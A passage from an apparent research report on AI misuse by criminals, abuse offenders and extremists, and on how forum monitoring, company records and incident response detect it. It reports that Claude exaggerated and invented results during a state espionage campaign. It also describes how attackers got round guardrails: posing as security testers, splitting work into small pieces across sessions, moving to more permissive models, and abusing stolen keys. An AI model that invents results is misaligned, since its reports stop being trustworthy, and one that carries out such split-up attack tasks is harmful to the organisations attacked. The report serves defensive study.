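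Counting only channels devoted to teaching would miss most tutorials on Telegram. *TeleHunt* classified only two of its 3,471 criminal communities as tutorial communities, but it sorted them by their main business, and many sellers teach as a sideline. In the *DarkGram* sample, 173 of the 849 posts with screenshots or videos also included instructions.

### Tutorials that software can follow

Some of the AI "skills" that forum members advertised in 2026 may be a new kind of tutorial. In the AI industry, a skill is a package of instructions for an AI agent. Trend Micro's *AI Skills as an Emerging Attack Surface in Critical Sectors* describes it as a mixture of text people can read and instructions a language model can carry out. HiddenLayer traces the format to Anthropic, which published it as an open standard in December 2025. Hughes and colleagues do not say whether the forum sellers meant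 these packages or human expertise, so the size of the criminal trade in such packages is unclear.

An agent can follow a skill immediately, whereas a person has to study a tutorial first. If criminal skills work, harm may follow publication sooner, and beginners may ask fewer of the questions that reveal who is trying a method. But an analyst who obtains a skill has something close to a complete crime script.

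Fake skills are already common on public marketplaces. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (February 2026) reported hundreds of malicious skills for OpenClaw, a popular AI agent, disguised as helpful automation. The marketplace introduced screening, but Unit 42 still found five unblocked malicious skills between February and May. The attackers were targeting ordinary users, so these figures do not measure how much criminals teach one another. But criminals who buy skills also risk having their passwords stolen, a greater danger than wasting money on a fake PDF. Careful buyers will probably ask other forum members whether a skill is safe, and watchers could learn from those questions which skills people want to use.

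## What have child-protection and counter-extremism groups found in closed communities?

Guides to AI also circulate in child-abuse and extremist communities. Most security firms give these communities little attention because their customers face other threats, so non-profit groups do most of the monitoring. The most important of these groups for AI is the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material online and gets it removed. It found offenders' first AI guides in March 2023 and has published counts of AI-generated abuse imagery ever since, so readers can compare a warning from a forum with what followed.

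### Who may look, and how they judge an image

In Britain, opening a child abuse image on a screen can count in law as making a copy, which is a crime. The Sexual Offences Act 2003 provides a defence for people who must do so to prevent, detect or investigate crime. Police chiefs and prosecutors have signed a memorandum on how that defence applies to analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF). Researchers who collect terrorist manuals rely on a "reasonable excuse" defence in the Terrorism Act 2000, which since 2019 has explicitly covered journalism and academic research.

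According to IWF's *How AI is being abused to create child sexual abuse imagery* (2023), its analysts may search public parts of the internet, including dark-web forums, but not peer-to-peer networks or encrypted chats. They cannot buy images, so they seldom see what is behind a paywall, and in 2023 they had no authority to test the AI models that offenders were sharing. They rely on the police for information about these areas.

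An analyst who finds a criminal AI image has to decide which law it breaks. An image that looks like a photograph is a "pseudo-photograph" under the Protection of Children Act 1978, while one that looks like a cartoon or drawing falls under the Coroners and Justice Act 2009, which has more conditions and shorter sentences. Analysts grade the realistic images by severity, from Category A (the worst) to C, and estimate the child's age. They also turn each image into a hash, a digital fingerprint that lets others recognise copies. Several analysts said AI images were harder to grade than ordinary ones, partly because they had to judge how realistic an image looked when they knew it was artificial.

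### One forum in September 2023

The IWF's first large count covered the 20,254 AI-generated images that users posted to one dark-web forum in September 2023. The IWF set aside 9,146 that showed no children or were clearly legal, and 12 analysts spent 87.5 hours assessing the other 11,108. They judged 2,978 to be criminal, which is 27% of the images they assessed and 15% of all those posted. Of the criminal images, 2,562 were realistic enough to count as pseudo-photographs.

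The IWF lists several reasons for caution. The forum's users preferred milder images, almost exclusively of girls. A few regular users posted large batches, so the total could have changed noticeably if one of them had left. AI images were also still a small part of what offenders shared on the dark web, although several long-established forums had opened AI sections that year.

Some forum users admired the realism of AI images. Others said they were not interested, or they insulted the people who posted the images. The IWF thought uninterested users might even be the vast majority. The imagery still spread, because a minority could produce it in bulk. Similar scepticism was widespread on hacking forums in 2023, but there it coincided with little visible harm.

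### What the guides revealed

By October 2023, the IWF had found only two complete guides, the March guide to making images and a May guide to adapting models, along with a few one-page guides. The March guide was already out of date. Analysts suggested that the technology was changing too fast for long guides to be worth the effort, and most advice appeared in ordinary posts instead. Counting tutorials would therefore have shown very little activity, even though one forum had just over 100 posts claiming to share adapted models and the most popular threads had tens of thousands of views.

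Analysts learned more from the guides and posts about the weak points in prevention than about the scale of the problem. Offenders could legally download everything they needed and run it offline, where no company could refuse a request or keep a record of it. They were also making new images of children whose abuse was already on record. Commercial activity was minor, so prices and sales would have given a much weaker warning than free sharing did. One account that the IWF examined had 70 paying members and earned its operator $316.50 a month.

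Two other teams reached similar conclusions. In *Generative ML and CSAM* (2023), Thiel, Stroebel and Portnoff, from the Stanford Internet Observatory and the American child-protection non-profit Thorn, estimated that realistic AI images made up less than 1% of the files in a sample of abuse communities, and expected the share to grow. Davy and Lundrigan of Anglia Ruskin University read about a year of dark-web discussions for *Artificial Intelligence-Produced Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2024). They found offenders teaching themselves from guides and videos, swapping advice, and using abuse images they already owned to make new ones. Forum members called skilled makers "artists". The study covers learning and motivation, not output, but it shows that the interest the IWF saw in 2023 lasted.

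### What later counts showed

The IWF repeated its forum study from 9 March to 7 April 2024. MSPoweruser's *UK anti-child porn organization reports surge in porn AI deepfakes* (2024) reports more than 12,000 new AI images in that month. NBC News' *More AI-generated child sex abuse material is being posted online* reports that 3,512 images and videos were criminal, about 18% more than in the first study. About 90% of the images were realistic enough to be treated as photographs, according to YJLC's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025), compared with 86% of the criminal images in 2023.

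The IWF's hotline, which takes reports from the public and also searches for material, recorded much faster growth. The IWF's *AI-generated child sexual abuse* lists 51 web addresses with criminal AI imagery for 2023, 42 of them with realistic images. The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026) gives 193 reports with realistic imagery for 2024 and 491 for 2025.

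| Measure | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal AI images on one forum in a month | 2,978 | 3,512 | — | — |
| Hotline reports with realistic AI imagery | 42 | 193 | 491 | — |
| Criminal AI videos | — | 13 | 3,443 | — |
| Criminal AI still images | — | about 7,000 | 4,512 | 6,310 |
| Children's reports of suspected fakes of themselves | — | — | 397 | 420 |

The 2024 figure of about 7,000 is an estimate based on the 2025 count. IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown* (2026) counts 8,029 realistic images and videos in 2025, 14% more than the year before. Almost all of the 2024 material must have been still images, since IWF's *Internet Watch Foundation finds 260-fold increase in AI-generated CSAM* (2026) records only 13 videos for that year.

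The IWF found more AI images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026), but 2025 was a low year for still images because so much of the new material was video. The pace in early 2026 was less than double that of 2024.

Image counts are also a poor measure of the number of victims. IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* warns that creators sometimes make large sets showing the same child. Reports from children themselves are closer to a count of people harmed. Children make these reports through Report Remove, which the IWF runs with the helpline Childline. By the end of June 2026, the service had confirmed criminal material in 268 reports involving suspected fakes, according to the safeguarding board ESCB.

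Some of those children were probably targeted by people who have never visited a dark-web forum. The IWF mentioned cases in 2023 of pupils in Spain and Denmark using "nudifying" tools on schoolmates. In *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025), Thorn surveyed 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20. About one in eight knew someone who had been targeted with fake nudes. The few who admitted making such images had mostly found the tools through app stores, search engines and social media. Forum monitoring did not directly cover this group.

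### From a forum post to an Act of Parliament

The IWF published its findings on 25 October 2023, shortly before the British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. It pointed out that the Serious Crime Act 2015 had made it an offence to possess a "paedophile manual" but left pseudo-photographs out of the definition, so a guide to making AI abuse images was legal even though the images themselves were illegal.

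The Crime and Policing Act 2026 closes the gap. Parliament took up the bill in 2025, and it received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026. A government factsheet, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), cites the guides of March and May 2023 as background to the change, so the path from forum to statute is unusually easy to follow. Part 5 of the Act contains three relevant offences:

- making, adapting, possessing or supplying an AI model or other tool designed to create child abuse images, with a maximum of five years in prison
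- possessing advice or guidance on creating such images, which extends the 2015 offence to AI
- running, maintaining or moderating an online service with the intention of facilitating child sexual abuse, with a maximum of ten years

The Act also lets ministers authorise organisations to possess abuse-image tools for testing, which would remove one of the limits the IWF faced in 2023.

Only some of the Act's provisions came into force on 29 June, according to DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), and the official text of 25 August still marked all three offences as not yet in force. On 15 October the Home Office published *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), police guidance on separate offences covering nudification tools. In November the regulator Ofcom proposed stricter rules for platforms on abuse material, including AI-generated material, with fines of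 up to 10% of global revenue, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Strikes Back Against AI Child Abuse With Tough New Rules* (2026).

### How much warning was there?

Lead time depends on whether one measures to the first AI reports or to a clear rise in them. The hotline received its first AI reports within months of the March 2023 guide, but too few to count as a rise. Reports had clearly grown by the following year. IWF's *Public exposure to ‘chilling’ AI child sexual abuse images and videos increases* counts 74 reports from April to September 2024, and The Independent's *AI-generated child sex abuse content increasingly found on open web* says this was more than in the previous 12 months.

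Reports rose fastest in the last three months of 2024. YJLC gives a 380% increase in criminal AI reports from 2023 to 2024, from 51 to about 245. April to September accounts for 74 of these, and January to March for fewer than 74, because those months fall in the preceding 12 months, which had fewer reports. That leaves roughly 100 or more for October to December, compared with 74 in the previous six months. This calculation assumes that the IWF defined a report in the same way throughout.

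| Forum evidence or warning | Later event | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| First guide, March 2023 | IWF's public report, October 2023 | 7 months |
| First guide, March 2023 | Sharp rise in hotline reports, from October 2024 | about 19 months |
| First short AI videos, by October 2023 | Surge in criminal AI videos, 2025 | at least 14 months |
| IWF's call to ban guides, October 2023 | Royal Assent, April 2026 | 30 months |

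The IWF's most impressive forecast was about video. In October 2023, when it had seen only a few short AI videos, it predicted that realistic full-motion video would become commonplace. Its analysts found nine new videos in their second forum study. The hotline counted only 13 in all of 2024, but 3,443 in 2025. A company or government that acted on the 2023 warning would have had more than a year to prepare.

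This is probably the clearest case in which activity on a forum gave early warning of a large rise in harm from AI. The warning still came too late for the first victims, because abuse images are harmful as soon as somebody makes or shares them, and the forum already had thousands when the IWF first counted.

The forum count also did not predict how large the growth would be. Criminal images on the forum rose by 18% between the two studies, while hotline reports of realistic images more than quadrupled from 2023 to 2024. Part of that difference may reflect how the hotline works. The IWF said in 2023 that it could raise its AI figures by searching where AI images were likely to be, but that this would take time away from images of real abuse. However, from April to September 2024, members of the public supplied 78% of the reports, and 73 of the 74 were about content on the ordinary web, so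 more searching by analysts cannot explain most of those reports.

The forums supplied details that a general prediction lacked, such as the re-use of known victims' images and the trade in adapted models, and those details shaped the new offences. A sceptic could still point out that, even without the forums, it was predictable that some people would use capable image models for abuse once they were free to download. One successful warning also doesn't show how often similar warnings prove false, and people remember this one because the harm occurred.

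### Why the signal was stronger than in hacking

An AI-generated abuse image is harmful as soon as it is made, whereas a hacker who uses AI for one step of a crime still has to complete the others. Someone monitoring a forum who finds such an image therefore knows that the method works.

Open-weight image models were also already good enough for offenders in 2023, whereas hackers mostly wanted commercial models with guardrails. Offenders gain attention and other images by sharing what they make, while hackers gain by keeping a good method secret. For both reasons, silence about AI on these forums would be stronger evidence that it had not caught on than silence on hacking forums would be.

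### Extremists: propaganda and operational help

Extremist communities can help test this explanation because they use AI for propaganda, which they want people to see, and may also use it to plan attacks, which they want to keep secret.

Tech Against Terrorism, a non-profit that helps platforms remove terrorist content, published *Early terrorist experimentation with generative artificial intelligence services* in November 2023. Its analysts had archived more than 5,000 pieces of AI-generated content from terrorist and violent extremist channels, and they judged that the users were probably still experimenting. They had also found a far-right channel's guide to making extremist memes with image generators, and a guide to using AI tools without being identified, from a technical-support group that backs Islamic State. In February 2024, a media group aligned with al-Qaeda advertised online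 workshops on AI.

Finished propaganda soon followed. The Global Network on Extremism and Technology, a research network based at King's College London, described in *AI-Powered Jihadist News Broadcasts* (2024) how Islamic State supporters produced news bulletins with AI-generated presenters after the March 2024 attack on a Moscow concert hall. Monitoring groups could see the propaganda itself, as they could with abuse images, but its effect is much harder to measure. An abuse image is a crime whoever sees it, while a propaganda video matters mainly if it recruits or incites somebody. A total of 5,000 items does not show whether any did, nor does it show a trend without a second count made in the same way.

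The guides that these groups described were mostly about making content and staying anonymous, so they are weak evidence for or against AI giving operational help, meaning help with choosing a target, making a weapon or carrying out an attack. Someone planning violence has good reason not to publish a useful answer from a chatbot. Police said that the soldier who blew up a truck outside a Las Vegas hotel on 1 January 2025 had asked ChatGPT about explosives, and federal investigators said that the man who bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs that May had asked an AI chat program similar questions. Neither man needed a guide from an extremist forum to ask them. Before the attacks, probably only the two men and the companies that ran the chatbots had any record of the questions.

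## What do AI companies see in their own records, and how do they use forum intelligence?

Usually only an AI company holds evidence like the two bombers' questions. Its platform records, meaning the account data and conversations from its own models, cover people who never visit a forum, and they often begin before a crime does. But a company sees only activity on its own models, and it seldom learns what happened after a conversation ended. Cases are most informative when somebody could match a company's records with a forum post or with an investigation at a victim.

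### How a company finds misuse

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists four sources of leads: detection tools, the staff who enforce the company's rules, intelligence partners and public information. Investigators then review the activity, try to work out who is behind it, and ban the accounts.

The detection tools include classifiers, which are programs that score requests and can block them. In May 2026 one blocked a request for help with a grant application for research on making the chikungunya virus spread more easily. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the block led investigators to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to AI models.

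Companies also find leads by linking accounts to known hackers. In another of OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* case studies (2025), investigators tied ChatGPT accounts to hacking groups that security firms had already described. In at least one case, the account's email address had reportedly also been used to send phishing messages. Such links can expose accounts before they are used. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes four accounts that North Korean hackers opened in October 2024, using internet addresses and domains that other companies had reported. Automatic checks banned two of them immediately, and the hackers abandoned the others without typing a prompt.

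AI companies discover some operations only through outside tips or manual investigation. The All Eyes on Wagner project tipped off Anthropic about a Russian propaganda operation at a radio station in the Central African Republic. In another case, Anthropic's staff searched for suspicious activity themselves and found a Chinese group attacking Vietnamese telecommunications companies. That campaign lasted nine months, so the automatic systems had presumably missed it for some time.

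### What the records leave out

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) points out that criminals use more than one company's models. A Chinese studio that ran more than 20 fraudulent dating apps used Claude for the conversations, a second model to suggest replies for its human workers, and a third to make pictures. Anthropic counted more than 4,700 AI personas talking to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. Claude's instructions looked like those for an ordinary role-playing app, and no single conversation revealed the fraud.

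Once a model runs on the user's own computer, its developer can't see how it is used. A consultant in Mali used Claude to help build a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards, but the finished system ran on local models, so Anthropic's ban ended Claude's help with the engineering but didn't stop the surveillance.

Stolen and resold access hides who is sending requests, so companies cannot tell how many criminals there are from the number of accounts they ban. One French-speaking activist attacked political organisations for a month using only stolen keys, so the requests appeared to come from the keys' owners. In another case, an account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers.

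The purpose of a request can also be unclear, because criminals and legitimate security testers ask for much of the same work. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from one Iranian user, but its guardrails worked less consistently when the user split the work into small pieces across several sessions.

Finally, a company may see someone build a tool without learning whether it harmed anyone. Anthropic says it can no longer see influence operations once they go live and then relies on public reporting and other companies' data. Outside sources can also help with malware. In one case, samples appeared on VirusTotal within two hours of Claude writing the code, which suggested that someone might be using it.

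### A ransomware seller seen from both sides

Understanding one case in Anthropic's August 2025 report required both forum posts and the company's own records. A person in Britain had been selling ransomware on Dread, CryptBB and Nulled since at least January 2025, for $400 to $1,200 depending on the package. On the forums, this looked like any other sale. Anthropic's records showed that the seller apparently needed Claude to write the encryption and to fix it when it failed.

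This case matters for the argument from silence. Hughes and colleagues expected criminals who gained from AI to sell something, and this criminal did. But a buyer doesn't need to know how a seller wrote a program, and a search for AI terms will miss an advertisement that doesn't mention AI. Forum researchers may therefore have seen programs written with AI without realising it. The case is weaker evidence of harm, since Anthropic identified no buyers or victims.

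The same report describes a criminal who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to steal data and demand money for keeping it private. The campaign potentially affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. Claude helped break into networks, sorted the stolen files, and used victims' financial records to suggest how much to demand. Ransom demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000. Anthropic did not report whether anyone paid.

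Anthropic identified this campaign in June 2025. Members of the forums in the Cambridge archive hardly discussed using agents to run criminal operations until 2026, so platform records gave a signal about six months earlier.

### The espionage report and its critics

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected hackers whom it later linked to the Chinese state. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes about 30 targets and a handful of confirmed break-ins. The hackers told Claude they worked for security companies and were testing defences. Their software divided each attack into small technical tasks, gave these to several copies of Claude, and combined the results.

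Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, based on the number, speed and pattern of requests. The estimate doesn't measure how important each task was, and people still chose the targets and approved the move from scouting to attack. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have passwords that did not work, so the hackers had to check its results.

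Many security specialists were unimpressed by Anthropic's report. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other organisations check whether the same attackers have been in their networks. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes a consultant who called the report "90% Flex 10% Value". The article contrasts it with a report published a month earlier by the security company Volexity, which did include indicators. Jacob Klein of Anthropic told CyberScoop that he could not reveal all the evidence pointing to China.

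The critics showed that outsiders could not verify the report, not that it was wrong. Anthropic's admission that Claude invented results makes the account somewhat more believable, since a company that only wanted to advertise its model would have had reason to omit it. Anthropic also said it had informed affected organisations where appropriate, which helps the victims it identified but not those it missed. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic answered part of the criticism by listing internet addresses, domains and other traces for several cases.

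### The 2026 reports

Most company reports are collections of cases, which cannot show whether misuse is becoming more serious. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) tried to measure this in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, using 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned between March 2025 and March 2026. They gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding points for the user's threat profile, Claude's contribution, and the actual or possible damage. The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second.

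About two-thirds of the users (560) sought help with malicious software, but only 54 used Claude to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network. Those 54 had the highest average scores of any group. Technical skill predicted the rest of the score poorly.

Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the rise. Their selection of accounts could also explain some of it, because they included only accounts with enough detail to classify. Suppose each half-year had 1,000 malicious accounts, of which 300 were riskier. If investigators documented 120 of the riskier accounts and 245 of the others in the first half-year, the riskier share would be 33%. If they then concentrated on serious cases and documented 240 and 189 in the second, the share would be 56%, even though the users had not changed. These figures are invented, but the published percentages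 could have risen for a similar reason.

The September 2026 report covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding money, broke into one software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. AI agents did nearly all the work. The French-speaking activist broke into at least 14 of 42 targets. Several attackers used publicly available agentic offensive frameworks, software that lets a model run hacking tools through many steps. Anthropic found no use of its most capable models in these cases, except in one attempt to copy a model's abilities.

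OpenAI's cases look more like ordinary crime. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counted more than 40 networks that OpenAI had disrupted and reported since February 2024. One was an organised scam network, apparently in Cambodia, that used AI to do its existing work faster and with fewer mistakes. Like the forum studies, OpenAI found that criminals were generally adding AI to established routines, but its evidence came from the kind of professional fraud gang that those studies largely miss. Romance scams and covert influence operations dominate the cases in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026).

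A Russian espionage group tampered with hotel Wi-Fi systems to send guests malicious software, and Microsoft published a report on the method in July 2026. Two months later, Anthropic described how the same hackers had used Claude to rebuild their tools whenever security products detected them. Someone investigating an infected laptop could have found the software but would have had trouble seeing how the hackers kept changing it.

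### The criminals' zero-day

In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed criminals had developed with AI. The exploit let an attacker with a valid password bypass two-factor authentication in a popular system administration tool. Prominent criminal groups had planned to use it against many victims at once.

Google had "high confidence" that an AI model helped both to find the flaw and to write the attack, though it did not think the model was its own Gemini. The script contained long, textbook-style explanations and a severity score that the model had apparently made up. The flaw was also of a type that language models are increasingly good at spotting, a logic error in which the developer had written an exception that contradicted the security rule. Traditional scanning tools mostly look for crashes and unsafe handling of data instead.

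The script's style is strong evidence that AI wrote the code, but much weaker evidence that AI found the flaw. A person could have found it and asked a model to write the program. Suppose code in this style would appear 95% of the time if AI had found the flaw, and 60% of the time if a person had, because so many programmers now use AI. The likelihood ratio would be only about 1.6. The flaw is a logic mistake, which adds some support for AI having found it, although people find logic mistakes too.

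Google told the software's maker about the flaw and said this "may have prevented its use". SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reports that the maker issued a fix and that the criminals' errors had probably interfered with the attack, so it is unclear how much harm Google's intervention prevented.

Anthropic later had more direct evidence about a different group. Chinese-speaking hackers, two of them undergraduates, had set up Claude to search for unknown flaws around the clock. One of their automated routines produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month, and in its own laboratory the group confirmed several flaws in a security product. Anthropic could follow the search, so it did not have to infer AI's role from the finished code.

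Hughes and colleagues found no credible account on the forums of anyone using a language model to find new flaws, although their data ran until two months after Google's announcement. Both findings can be true, because established criminals who already have partners don't need to advertise for them. The Google case shows that the lack of discussion among ordinary forum members was a poor guide to what better-organised criminals could do, but it doesn't show that those members had gained the same ability.

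### Three vantage points

The third main source of evidence is incident response, in which specialists investigate a break-in for the victim. The table compares it with forums and platform records.

| | Forums | Platform records | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| People covered | Those who talk, buy or sell where watchers can read | Users of one company's models, including people who never post | Attackers whose victims notice and call for help |
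| Typical delay | Posts are readable at once, but may appear long after a method first works | From seconds to months before a ban, then often two to ten months before publication | Starts after the break-in, sometimes much later |
| Main bias | Too many beginners, boasts and advertisements | Too many users who are careless or whom the company knows how to detect | Too many large organisations that can pay investigators; AI leaves few certain traces |
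| Outside checking | Good for open forums, poor for private collections | Poor, because outsiders cannot read the conversations | Fair when investigators publish indicators, though victims are often anonymous |

The sources are most useful when analysts can check them against one another. In October 2025 Volexity concluded that a China-linked group, UTA0388, was using language models. Volexity had no access to the group's conversations and relied on the speed and variety of the group's campaigns and on odd decisions that a person would be unlikely to make. It admitted that no single clue could prove the group was using them. The same month, OpenAI reported banning ChatGPT accounts whose activity overlapped with that group's. Volexity's inference from the attacks and OpenAI's records thus supported the same conclusion, though they were not fully independent because OpenAI used outside reporting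 to make the match.

Google has an unusual advantage because it runs Gemini and also owns Mandiant, a large incident-response firm. Its May 2026 report drew on both, and on its own research. Investigators also benefit when criminals are careless. *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Google found an AI attack system and stolen data on a server its operator had left exposed. Investigators can see both the tool and its results on such a server, but Google did not disclose how many of the attacks had succeeded.

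### From intelligence to enforcement

AI companies use underground intelligence most clearly when they ban accounts. In OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025), investigators linked several ChatGPT accounts to Russian-speaking criminals who had posted evidence of their work in a Telegram channel. The users were trying to develop programs that steal passwords and control other people's computers. The posts helped investigators identify them, which might not have been possible from the code alone.

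Bans often delay misuse only briefly. After Anthropic banned the accounts behind the covert research platform in May 2026, its operator returned within days. The operator also changed the software to send sensitive biology questions to more permissive models. A ban can therefore remove a problem from one company's records without ending it.

Investigations also lead to changes in guardrails. Anthropic added ways to detect people uploading, changing or generating malicious software after it found the ransomware seller, and began developing a classifier for campaigns like the one against 17 organisations. Guru and colleagues describe using their analysis to focus classifiers more on activity inside victims' networks. These changes followed from what the company saw on its own platform. There is much less public evidence of a forum post leading directly to a new guardrail, though a company would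 have little reason to announce that it had fixed a jailbreak it read about.

In December 2024 Microsoft sued members of a network it calls Storm-2139, which had used customers' exposed keys to get into AI services, bypassed the guardrails and resold the access. Buyers used it to make harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities. A court order allowed Microsoft to seize a website the network depended on, and in February 2025 the company named four defendants in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft was also monitoring the group's channels, where members speculated about who would be named. Some then wrote to Microsoft's lawyers to blame one another. Monitoring the channels let Microsoft see how enforcement was affecting the group, which it could not have learned from account records.

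When criminals use several models, companies can fill the gaps in their own records by sharing information. In the dating-app case, Anthropic passed details to the other AI companies involved and to Apple and Google, which run the app stores. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, provides a more regular channel. In March 2025 it announced that its members had agreed to exchange information about threats, weaknesses in models and worrying capabilities. The exchanges are private, so outsiders cannot tell how often they lead to a ban.

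### Choosing which cases to publish

Anthropic describes its September 2026 cases as the most notable and novel it had found, not as typical misuse. Readers who treat a collection like this as representative will overestimate how skilled and ambitious the average offender is.

Companies also have an interest in publishing frightening cases, which make their models look powerful and their security teams look alert. After the espionage report, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of trying to get open models regulated out of existence. LeCun had an interest too, since Meta released such models. Companies also have a reason to publish too little, because reporting misuse can make a company look less safe than a competitor that says nothing. Anthropic did include embarrassing details, such as Claude's work over many sessions for Chinese officials who were monitoring dissidents.

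Some secrecy is reasonable. An exact account of how investigators found a criminal would help other criminals avoid detection, and conversations may contain the private data of victims and innocent users. In its biology cases, Anthropic withheld the names of institutions and organisms, partly because the scientists may not have intended harm and publicity could endanger them.

These reasons apply much more to details than to totals. A company could publish how many accounts it reviewed, how many it banned and how many bans it reversed without exposing anyone. Guru and colleagues came closest with their 832 accounts, but did not give the total number of bans or say how many of their cases began with a forum post. That last figure would help outsiders estimate how much forum monitoring adds to what a company would have found anyway.

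## How well has underground talk predicted cyberattacks in the past?

In cybersecurity, a field close to AI misuse, researchers have measured how much online talk adds to other evidence. Since 2015 they have tried to predict which software flaws attackers will exploit and when particular companies will be attacked, and checked the predictions against what happened. Online talk helped in some tests, but data that was easier to obtain often did as well or better.

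Software flaws suit this research because they are well documented. A reported flaw normally gets a CVE number, which identifies it in a public list, and a publication date in the US National Vulnerability Database. Security products later record attacks that use the flaw. A researcher can collect posts that mention a CVE number, predict whether attackers will use the flaw, and check the prediction against the attack records.

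Researchers who predicted attacks at random would usually be wrong. Cyentia's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* reports that attackers have used only about 6% of published flaws, and that fewer than 5% of that 6% affected more than a tenth of organisations.

### Twitter as a warning system

Sabottke, Suciu and Dumitras (2015), in *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of Social Media*, tested whether Twitter could give early warning. From February 2014 to January 2015 they collected 287,717 tweets containing CVE numbers. They trained a program on the wording of the tweets, the accounts that posted them and the entries in flaw databases. They counted a flaw as exploited if Symantec's security products had a signature for recognising attacks on it. Only 77 (1.3%) of the roughly 5,900 flaws disclosed that year had one.

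The standard severity score, CVSS, rates each flaw from 0 to 10. Its precision in predicting attacks stayed below 9% at every cut-off. The Twitter program reached 45% precision, with a median lead time of two days. The program was also more precise than predictions based on the flaw databases alone, so the tweets improved its precision.

The two-day lead is over Symantec, though, and attackers may have started before Symantec noticed them. In about 20% of cases, Symantec had a signature before the first tweet. The program did give an early warning of Heartbleed, a serious flaw in widely used encryption software. It flagged the flaw three hours after the first tweet, while the first known attacks came 21 hours after disclosure.

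Some of the useful tweets came from defenders. The word "patch" was a sign of real attacks because people were telling one another to update after attacks had begun, so the program was partly detecting attacks already under way. The word "0day" was a sign that somebody had published demonstration code, but not that criminals were using it.

The program was also cheap to mislead. Sabottke and colleagues found that 15,000 fake Twitter accounts would cost less than $300. In a simulation, an attacker who used such accounts to send more than 300,000 realistic tweets cut the program's precision to about 20%. Flooding a vetted forum would be harder, but forums have far fewer posts about any one flaw, so a few false posts could have a larger effect.

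### How easy tests flatter a prediction

Two years later, a team at MIT Lincoln Laboratory showed how much the results of such studies depend on the test. Bullough, Yanchenko and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting Exploitation of Disclosed Software Vulnerabilities Using Open-source Data*, used 38,129 flaws published between 2009 and 2015 and tried to predict which would have public exploit code, meaning a program that demonstrates an attack. They measured success with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1:

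F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

They then made the test more realistic, one step at a time.

| Test | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Equal numbers of flaws with and without exploit code | 0.84 |
| The real proportion, 17% with exploit code | 0.69 |
| Training on older flaws and testing on newer ones | 0.39 |
| Leaving out flaws that already had exploit code at publication | 0.05 |

The second test still mixed old and new flaws at random, so the program could learn from flaws newer than those it was tested on. The last step lowered the program's performance most because the majority of flaws with exploit code already had it when the database published them. Looking these up in a public archive would have found 59.3% of the flaws with exploit code, with no false alarms. Most of the program's apparent skill at prediction came from recognising flaws whose exploit code anyone could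 already have looked up.

Bullough and colleagues also compared tweets with the official description of each flaw, which is free and available on the day of publication, and found that the tweets brought no improvement. This does not quite contradict the earlier study, because Sabottke and colleagues predicted real attacks, while Bullough and colleagues predicted published code. But it shows that a program can score respectably using online talk that merely repeats the official description.

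### What dark-web mentions added

Tweets mostly show what security professionals are saying. Nunes, Diab and colleagues (2016) at Arizona State University instead collected posts from criminal forums and markets. In *Darknet and Deepnet Mining for Proactive Cybersecurity Threat Intelligence*, they reported that their system produced an average of 305 warnings a week. It found 92% of the hacking products on markets and 80% of the hacking discussions on forums, but those figures measure how well it recognised relevant posts, not whether attacks followed.

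Almukaynizi (2019), in *Proactive Identification of Cybersecurity Threats Using Online Sources*, used the same kind of collection to study outcomes for 12,598 flaws published in 2015 and 2016. Attackers had used 306 of them (2.4%). The study compared mentions on more than 120 underground sites with two public sources: the Exploit Database, an archive of exploit code, and the Zero Day Initiative, which pays researchers who report flaws. The precision, recall and likelihood ratios below are calculated from the study's counts.

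| Source | Flaws listed | Of these, used by attackers | Precision | Recall | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit Database | 799 | 74 | 9% | 24% | 4.1 |
| Zero Day Initiative | 824 | 95 | 12% | 31% | 5.2 |
| Underground sites | 378 | 52 | 14% | 17% | 6.4 |

An underground mention was the strongest of the three signals by a small margin, but it missed five out of six of the flaws that attackers used. The counts include mentions made after an attack, so they overstate how much warning anyone would have had.

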